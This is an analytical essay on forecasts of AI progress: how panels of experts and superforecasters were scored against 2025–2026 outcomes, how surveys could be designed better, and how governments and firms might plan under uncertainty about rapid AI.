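Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score, where lower is better, for LEAP's yes-or-no questions because it rewards honest forecasts. A panelist who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. They note that large prizes for the top performers can weaken this incentive, because a panelist may then gain by gambling on extreme answers.

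### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. In 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast whether AI would solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, though a quarter of experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. These figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, who worked on LEAP.

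AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved that a solution can "blow up", with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked proofs endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

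If we count these proofs as a yes, a 20% forecast for 2030 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. The 60% forecast for 2040 scores 0.16.

However, LEAP can't have resolved the question yet. To count as "solved", a problem needs the Clay Institute's recognition, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Riemann proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of code. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still lacked a full mathematical explanation and the institute's recognition. A panel of five mathematicians would also have to agree that AI's contribution "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The panel might disagree about Navier–Stokes, since OpenAI's agents built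 on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain had developed without AI.

To count by the end of 2030, a proof must appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute must then act quickly. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, Mayland puts the gap between publication and recognition at seven years. A similar gap would make the official answer for 2030 "no", although AI solved the problem four years earlier:

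| Forecast for 2030 | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, about 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he had read the two-year rule and saw that almost nothing could satisfy it in time. His forecast will almost certainly score well, but we can learn little from it about how soon he expected AI to solve a problem. The panel's 20% is ambiguous for the same reason. One panelist might have put the chance of a timely AI proof at 40% and the chance that the Clay Institute would then recognise it by 2030 at 50%, which gives 20%. Another might have ignored the rules and put the chance of an AI proof alone at 20%.

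A survey designer who wants to measure expectations about AI should ask about the two events separately, for example with one question on when a proof will pass a formal computer check and another on how long recognition will take.

Mayland's forecast for 2030 was higher than the median mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was almost right about the date, though OpenAI solved one before DeepMind.

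### Why one event can't settle calibration

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so an early proof doesn't show that a 20% forecast was wrong. The 2026 proofs are still evidence that the probability was higher, though not conclusive evidence. Suppose that before them you thought the right probability for an early proof was equally likely to be 20% or 60%. An early proof is three times as likely if 60% was right, so the chance that 60% was right rises from 50% to 75%.

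Even with 20 such questions, the result depends a lot on luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, we would expect four to happen, but the actual number would be anywhere from one to seven about 95% of the time.

Questions about AI are also related. The same general improvement in AI's mathematical ability led to both the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so counting them as two separate failures would exaggerate the evidence against the panel. Forecasters who misjudged one trend could get a hundred questions about test scores wrong. A better test would cover subjects with different causes, such as mathematics, robotics, electricity use and hiring.

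### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to such a test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. They exchanged arguments as well as forecasts, and made their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, while others specialised in risks such as nuclear war and pandemics.

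The institute reported its first accuracy results in September 2025, by which time 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
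| Score achieved on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four measures, the superforecasters by more. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Four related questions can't prove a general bias, but the results are a good reason not to treat superforecasters' low probabilities for rapid AI progress as a neutral baseline.

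On climate technology, participants made the opposite mistake:

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual figure for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture and hydrogen, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. A planner therefore can't just adjust every technology forecast upwards. Perhaps forecasters underestimate progress in software, which companies can improve and copy cheaply, and overestimate it in technology that needs factories and pipelines. These results fit that explanation, but two climate measures are too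 few to establish it.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors both rules. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

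People who expected a long-term catastrophe were about as accurate on these three-year questions as people who didn't, so the tournament does little to help us decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

### Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison

In the tournament, experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. For several years, readers of AI forecasts had reason to think expertise made no difference.

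The belief came from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They compared 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet.

The dataset had columns for how each person had reached their prediction, including one labelled "expert authority", but none for whether the person was an expert. The "expert authority" category covered an AI researcher who gave a date from intuition and a journalist who repeated an expert's date, but not an AI researcher who reasoned from a model. It contained 62 predictions and the rest of the data contained 33, the same as the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper.

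Several people were therefore in both groups. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Repeated names of this kind made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they weren't the main problem. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied a new comparison of predictions by group:

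| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. People who choose to work on AGI probably already expected it to come early, so the table can't show that knowing the subject makes people expect AGI sooner.

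Even a correct comparison of dates wouldn't have shown who predicts well, because two groups can be equally wrong whether or not their dates match. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because it compares forecasts with outcomes. Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, and survey teams should do the same wherever privacy allows.

### How long a task AI can complete

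LEAP's spring 2026 forecast about software tasks soon looked out of date. The median expert expected the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. The increase to that level was already 84% of what the median expert had expected over eight months.

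Part of this jump is due to when METR publishes its results. Its staff need at least one or two weeks to test a model, and sometimes much longer, so the panelists were predicting what METR would publish as well as AI progress. The starting figure of 1.5 hours may already have been below what the best models could do when the survey opened.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours measure a task's difficulty rather than how long the AI works. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, and the 50% horizon is the longer length at which it crosses 50%.

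METR released its next major update on 20 November, under the title Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. We can't compare a work week directly with LEAP's 3.4 hours unless it refers to 80% success, but two rough estimates are possible:

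- If the work week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the two horizons is the same as for GPT-5 in 2025 (2 hours 17 minutes against 25 minutes), the 80% horizon is about 7 hours.
- If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since the Mythos result in May, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

Both estimates are at least twice what the median expert predicted for the end of 2026. They are also close to or above eight hours, which the median expert did not expect until 2030. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the forecast for the end of 2026 was very probably too low.

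Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have relied partly on progress through an unusually easy range of task lengths.

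Since the answer is a number of hours, the institute needs a scoring rule other than the Brier score. Suppose a panelist gives 5 hours as their 75% value, meaning they see a 75% chance that the result will be lower. If the result is 7 hours, the penalty is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and if it is 3 hours, the penalty is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The rule penalizes a result above 5 hours three times as heavily as one the same distance below because the panelist had said it was a third as likely. Over many questions, about half of the results should fall between a calibrated panelist's 25% and 75% values.

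*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a much bolder forecast for the same measure, a curve that reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of that year. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August, tdko, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was strong evidence against the curve. The best published figure was still only 1.5 hours the following April. This forecast overestimated progress during 2025, while another underestimated it a few months later.

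LEAP's panelists also predicted when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters on this benchmark, which compares AI forecasts with superforecasters' answers from 2024. AI hasn't clearly surpassed superforecasters yet, but that looks closer than most of the panel expected. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. It writes in *Not So Fast* that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's client work, though it admits that this is a small sample.

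### ESPAI's milestones

Grace and colleagues collected forecasts for 39 tasks in 2023, and some of the predicted dates have already proved too late. Solving a problem such as those on the Millennium list was one of the few tasks that researchers put more than ten years away, but AI did it in under three. In their survey, ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked only when a task would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, so the milestone doesn't depend on the Clay Institute accepting the solution.

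Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model without help. Both are probably feasible already, given that AI can complete software tasks lasting a day or more. The ESPAI forecasts are about what AI can do, so they could be right even if no shop trusted a payment site that AI built. A survey of adoption would have to ask how many shops use one.

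Early arrivals don't by themselves show that the researchers were too cautious. If their 50% dates were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive early. A milestone forecast for 2030 can also be counted as early in 2026, but it can't be counted as late until 2031. Counting only the successes so far will therefore make AI look faster than forecast, even if the forecasts were well calibrated. A fair count would include every task whose date has passed, and eventually the whole list, including physical tasks such as folding laundry and wiring a house.

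The earlier forecasts erred in both directions. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could arguably do it by the end of 2022. But when AI Impacts asked again about 18 of the 2016 tasks in newer surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of them. They also pushed back the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople.

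This is weaker evidence of overoptimism than it seems. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, whether or not AI could already do them. The analysts fitted gamma curves that start at zero in the year of the survey, so even a task AI had already mastered would get a future date. Adding an "AI can already do this" option would fix the problem, provided an independent panel also checked each task.

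### Driverless taxis and other slow arrivals

Forecasters have often expected adoption to happen faster than it did. In 2019, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that more than a million of its cars would be working as robotaxis in 2020. When LEAP's panelists considered driverless taxis in 2025, the background material from Murphy and colleagues listed Waymo as the only company offering them in the United States. Waymo was providing about 36,000 of the country's 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips, or 0.27%.

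The panelists then made their own forecasts. The median expert predicted a 7.3% share in 2027, which means tripling every year from 2024. Mayland predicted 2.2%, which means doubling every year:

- Tripling: 0.27% × 3 × 3 × 3 = 7.3%
- Doubling: 0.27% × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2.2%

Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company has to build cars and win approval city by city. LEAP can't score either forecast until the 2027 figures are in. Those figures will help test whether the experts who were too cautious about mathematics expected taxis to spread too quickly.

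Success on a benchmark may also be weaker evidence of how well AI does ordinary work than forecasters assume. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate jobs, because METR's test tasks are well specified and need little knowledge of a particular workplace. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. A survey with questions about benchmarks should therefore include at least one question about work that an employer would accept and pay for.

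## Using scenario answers in economic and policy planning

A finance ministry has to set budgets and taxes now, using forecasts that may turn out badly wrong. The economic effects survey connects the pace of AI to such decisions in three steps. Respondents first forecast the US economy, allowing for all the effects they expected from AI, ageing, trade and other causes. They then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Finally, they judged six policies.

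### What economists expected in each scenario

Karger and colleagues report these median forecasts from economists:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
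| Median household income after inflation, 2050 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

The small differences between the growth rates compound over time. The team calculates that the US economy would produce $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the rapid path, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion on the overall path.

If the economists were consistent, their overall forecast should be near the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by how likely they considered each scenario:

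- Slow: 38.6% × 2.0% = 0.77%
- Moderate: 47.4% × 2.8% = 1.33%
- Rapid: 14.0% × 3.5% = 0.49%
- Total: about 2.6%

This is close to the overall forecast of 2.5%. The same sum for the share of adults in the labour force gives 57.6%, compared with an overall forecast of 58.3%. The check is rough because it multiplies average probabilities by median forecasts.

Karger and colleagues also checked each person's answers separately, but their published rule flagged an answer only if the overall forecast and the weighted average of the person's scenario forecasts differed by more than five times the overall forecast. Someone with an overall growth forecast of 2.5% would have passed even if their weighted average was 14%. A second, stricter rule required the overall forecast to lie between the person's lowest and highest scenario forecasts, and the team dropped answers that broke it unless the person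 corrected them.

Planners also need to be careful about what they attribute to AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes official US budget projections, expects about 62% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, almost four points above the economists' forecast. But the economists expected 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, so the prospect of faster AI explains only about a quarter of the gap.

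The team's estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs in the rapid scenario comes from a similar subtraction. The slow and rapid forecasts differ by 4.2 points, which is 11 million people in a population of about 270 million adults, and the team rounded that down. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with slow and rapid progress may differ in other ways, so the subtraction doesn't isolate AI's effect. The estimate also relies on AI displacing hardly anyone in the slow scenario, although AI in that scenario can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

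### How much of the uncertainty comes from the scenarios

The weighted growth forecast barely depends on how likely rapid progress is. Doubling the weight on the rapid scenario to 28%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, raises the forecast only from 2.6% to 2.7%. The economists were very unsure about growth within the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range for the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

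Karger and colleagues measured this with a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of the forecasts into parts. The basic formula is:

Var(growth) = E[Var(growth | scenario)] + Var(E[growth | scenario])

Here "Var" means variance, "E" means average, and "|" means "assuming". The first part is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates.

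Suppose that rapid progress has a 15% chance, and that growth would average 3.9% with it and 2.5% without it, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in either case.

- Within scenarios: 2.2² = 4.84
- Between scenarios: 0.15 × 0.85 × (3.9 − 2.5)² = 0.25
- Share between scenarios: 0.25 ÷ 5.09 = 5%

These invented numbers give about the same share as the survey. The team then split each part again, into individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between people. For growth in 2045–2049, the results were:

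| Source of variation | Economists | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% | 26.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios (the last two rows combined) account for about 5% of the total variance. The method can produce a much larger share. In the team's illustration, two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress but only about 2% without it, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance.

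### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues conclude from the second and fourth rows of the table that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

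Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares published forecasts, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by three academic economists. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham points out that most academic forecasts assume AI won't become more capable, so they differ from the AI industry's forecasts even before any economic modeling. The estimates in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) range from 0.1% to 30% extra growth a year. The article attributes this gap to three assumptions, the first of which concerns what work AI can do.

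Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In July 2026, he signed a statement by economists calling for urgent action, and Fortune (2026) reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. This fits Cunningham's view, though it is only one case, and worrying about disruption isn't the same as forecasting faster growth.

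The survey's design may also have hidden some disagreement about AI. Respondents gave a full range of growth forecasts only for the rapid scenario and overall, so the team had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios in its analysis. Two invented economists show what this can do. Both expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate and 3.5% with rapid:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected growth if progress isn't rapid |
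|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara | 17% | 69% | 14% | 2.64% |
| Umar | 60% | 26% | 14% | 2.24% |

Tara and Umar disagree only about AI, but the merged analysis would count the 0.4-point gap between them as a disagreement about economics. Their weights on slow progress are the survey's lower and upper quartiles, so their disagreement is realistic in size. But if half of all economists were like Tara and half like Umar, the error would be only 0.7% of the total variance. Correcting it would raise the share due to disagreement about AI from 0.3% to about 1%, still far below the 19.4% due to disagreement about growth within a scenario. Separating the scenarios would also raise their total share of the variance, from about 5% to about 8% if we use the economists' medians.

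The dates are a bigger problem because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts are for 2045–2049. Two economists might agree about AI in 2030 and about how economies absorb technology, but one might expect AI to stall in 2031 while the other expects it to keep improving for two decades. The analysis would treat their different growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

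We can look for this effect by comparing the forecasts for 2045–2049 with those for 2025–2029, which can't depend on what AI does after 2030. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 14% of the variance for the earlier period and 31% for the later one. Some of that increase may come from different expectations about AI in the 2030s and 2040s. Among economists, the share rose only from 16% to 19%, so the conclusion about them seems more reliable. However, the earlier period isn't a clean test either, because it ends a year before the date the scenarios describe, and an AI system released in 2030 couldn't have raised growth in 2027.

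Another reason disagreement about AI accounts for only a small share of the variance is that the economists forecast modest growth. People who think rapid progress would add only a point or two to growth will have similar overall forecasts, however much they disagree about its probability. The probability greatly affects the overall forecast for people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 20% or 30%, but the survey had few of them, and the team capped the distributions at 10% growth to stop outliers from dominating the variance.

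Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems for the same scenario, but Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. In the written explanations, people who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than it described.

Both sides are probably right about the people they studied. Academic economists who read the same description of AI in 2030 still disagree a good deal about growth, and Cunningham's explanation doesn't account for that. But the much larger gap between these economists and the boldest forecasts from the AI industry may well be mostly about AI. A survey could test this by recruiting both economists and AI industry forecasters, asking them about growth in 2031–2035, and collecting a full range of forecasts for every scenario.

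### Which policies people supported

Respondents also said whether the US should adopt each of six policies. The table gives the share who answered "Yes, with at most minor alterations":

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
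| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Retraining was the most popular policy in every group. The groups differed most over job guarantees, which the public was about four times as likely as economists to support. Different expectations about the economy can't explain much of that gap, because the public's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% and the economists' was 2.5%.

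The economists' forecasts of the policies' effects don't explain their preferences either. Of the six policies, they expected the job guarantee to bring the most people into the labour force, but they supported it least. Karger and colleagues report that 56.8% opposed it. Economists evidently cared about things these forecasts didn't measure, such as whether the guaranteed jobs would be worth doing.

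Most of the questions were also double-barrelled, combining a policy with a way of paying for it. The basic income was $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% value-added tax on all goods and services. Among economists, 37.4% were in favour, 38.2% were against and the rest were unsure. Some objected to the tax, others to the likely effect on people's willingness to work. A split-sample test with two funding methods would show how much of the opposition was to the tax.

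We don't know whether people who expected faster AI progress preferred different policies. The team asked about support for policies without mentioning any scenario, and it broke down economic forecasts, but not policy answers, by the pace of progress people expected. Group averages show no clear pattern. AI experts thought rapid progress slightly more likely than economists did, and they supported a job guarantee much more but a basic income slightly less.

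The written comments suggest that the pace of AI progress could matter a great deal. Some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable if progress were rapid. Several economists feared that rapid automation would overwhelm retraining and similar programmes, even though the median economist expected retraining to bring more people into the labour force in the rapid scenario (one percentage point in 2030) than overall (half a point). A survey could ask whether the government should adopt each policy now, and whether it should adopt it if AI progress by 2030 turns out to be rapid. Governments could use the difference between the answers to identify policies to prepare but not yet start.

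### When is it worth preparing?

A government that is deciding whether to prepare for rapid progress can start with a simple rule from decision theory. Suppose that preparation costs C, and that it would avoid a loss of L if progress turned out to be rapid. With a probability p of rapid progress, the expected benefit of preparing is p × L. Preparation is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or:

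p > C ÷ L

Imagine that a state could spend $15 million on training centres, which would save it $100 million in lost wages and benefit payments if rapid progress put many people out of work. The ratio of cost to avoided loss is 15%. The median expert gave rapid progress a 10% chance in the economic effects survey and a 20% chance in LEAP:

| Chance of rapid progress | Expected saving | Cost | Decision |
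|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $15 million | Wait |
| 20% | $20 million | $15 million | Prepare |

The state would make opposite decisions depending on which survey it used. But the choice of survey matters only when the ratio is between 10% and 20%. Under either estimate, the state should build the centres if they cost $5 million and wait if they cost $40 million. A planner should therefore work out the ratio before considering which survey is better.

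Choosing the wrong survey would also cost less than it might seem. The state would lose an expected $5 million if it waited and the true probability was 20%, or if it built the centres and the true probability was 10%. A state that considers both estimates equally plausible would use 15%, which makes the two choices equally good.

The rule is easy to misapply, because it needs the probability of the loss, and the surveys give the probability of a scenario. Rapid progress might not put many people out of work, and moderate progress might. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even with rapid progress, compared with 5% overall. Suppose that the state puts the chance of mass job losses at 50% with rapid progress, 15% with moderate and 5% with slow. With the economists' average weights, the total is:

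(14.0% × 50%) + (47.4% × 15%) + (38.6% × 5%) = 16%

This is just above the 15% threshold, so the state should build the centres. More than half of the risk comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, because they are much more likely than the rapid one. A state that planned only for rapid progress would have compared 7% (14% × 50%) with the threshold and decided to wait.

The simple rule also assumes that the state can't postpone the decision. If the state could build the centres within six months, it might do better to watch the job market and act at the first signs of trouble, but if building took four years, waiting for clear evidence would mean opening them too late. A state that couldn't easily absorb a $100 million loss might also reasonably prepare even below the threshold, as people do when they buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss.

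### Planning without probabilities

Some governments and international bodies use scenarios without saying how likely they are. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and treats their likelihood as outside its scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, who wrote it, assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They found too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress.

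The British scenarios began with five uncertainties about AI, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the evidence and added a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from how widely people use AI.

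In two of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI follows the same technical path and matches most people at most mental tasks. In the first, people stay involved in most work and the economy creates many new jobs, while in the second, AI displaces workers on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad. If Karger and colleagues are right that most of the uncertainty lies within scenarios, planners need pairs like this, because three scenarios that differed only in AI's capability would leave out most of what could go wrong.

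Officials use the scenarios to stress-test policies by asking how a plan, such as a ten-year forecast of income tax receipts, would fare in each one. The scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy and consider what would change.

One argument for leaving out probabilities is that for some questions nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, so a figure such as 14% would look more precise than the evidence allows. Another is that officials given probabilities might plan only for the most likely scenario. An unlikely scenario can still expose a weakness in a plan, and a minister can discuss how to respond to a crisis without first agreeing that it is likely.

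The disadvantage is that a stress test can't show how much to spend. Planners sometimes deal with this by choosing the option with the smallest possible regret, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. Take the $15 million training centres again, and suppose that only rapid progress would cause the $100 million loss:

| | Progress isn't rapid | Progress is rapid | Largest regret |
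|---|---|---|---|
| Build the centres | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Wait | $0 | $85 million | $85 million |

Under this rule, the state should build whatever the chance of rapid progress, even if it is one in a million and building would waste money. Someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and that is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

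Scenarios can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The first British set dates from 2023, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. In the OECD's "stalls" scenario, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but by November 2026 AI could already complete some software tasks that take a person about a week. If experts updated the scenarios' probabilities every few months, planners would at least have a reason to give such a scenario less attention.

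The two methods work well in sequence. A department can first use scenarios without probabilities to find the futures in which its plan fails, including some that a panel of forecasters might never have thought of. It can then calculate what protection would cost in each of those futures and ask experts whether the chance of that failure is above or below the ratio of this cost to the loss avoided. Experts who can't choose between 8% and 25% may still be confident that the chance is more than 3%.

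## How organisations and workers act on what they expect

Companies, workers and students also have to make decisions before they know how fast AI will change their work. Three kinds of evidence show how their expectations affect what they do:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| People say what they plan to do | Their intentions and, if researchers return later, how many carried them out | Whether a belief about AI led to the plan |
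| Researchers compare people's expectations with their behaviour | Whether people who expect rapid change act differently | Whether the expectation caused the behaviour |
| Researchers change some people's expectations at random and observe what follows | The effect of that message on those people | Whether the effect lasts, or would be the same elsewhere |

Suppose accountants who expect rapid change are twice as likely as their colleagues to be taking an AI course. Their expectations may have led them to enrol, the course may have changed their expectations, or an enthusiastic employer may have encouraged both. Sending a forecast of rapid change to a random half of the accountants, then comparing enrolment between the two halves, would help separate these explanations. Such experiments are rare, and most of the evidence about AI consists of correlations like the one in this example.

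### What executives expect

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers used existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. Executives said how AI had affected their firm's number of employees and its sales per employee, the study's measure of productivity, over the past three years, and how they expected it to affect both over the next three.

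| | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on employment | About 0% | −0.7% |
| Average effect on productivity | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Firms giving no effect on employment | Over 90% | 63% |
| Firms giving no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |

The averages depend on how the team turned ranges into numbers. Respondents chose from five options, and the team counted every change of more than 5% as 7.5%. About 8% of firms expected AI to cut employment by more than 5%. If those firms expected an average cut of 15%, the expected fall across all firms would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%. The survey would solve this problem by asking respondents who choose an extreme option to give a number.

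British executives expected the largest cuts, at 1.4%. When the team asked British firms the same question in early 2025, the average was 0.8%. Among British firms that expected cuts, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people.

Employees were more hopeful than executives. About 3,000 people in the United States answered the same questions in December 2025, and the employees among them expected, on average, that AI would raise employment at their employer by 0.5% over three years. US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. The two samples cover different employers, but the gap is wide enough that at least one group is probably wrong. If the employees are wrong, many of them may see too little reason to retrain.

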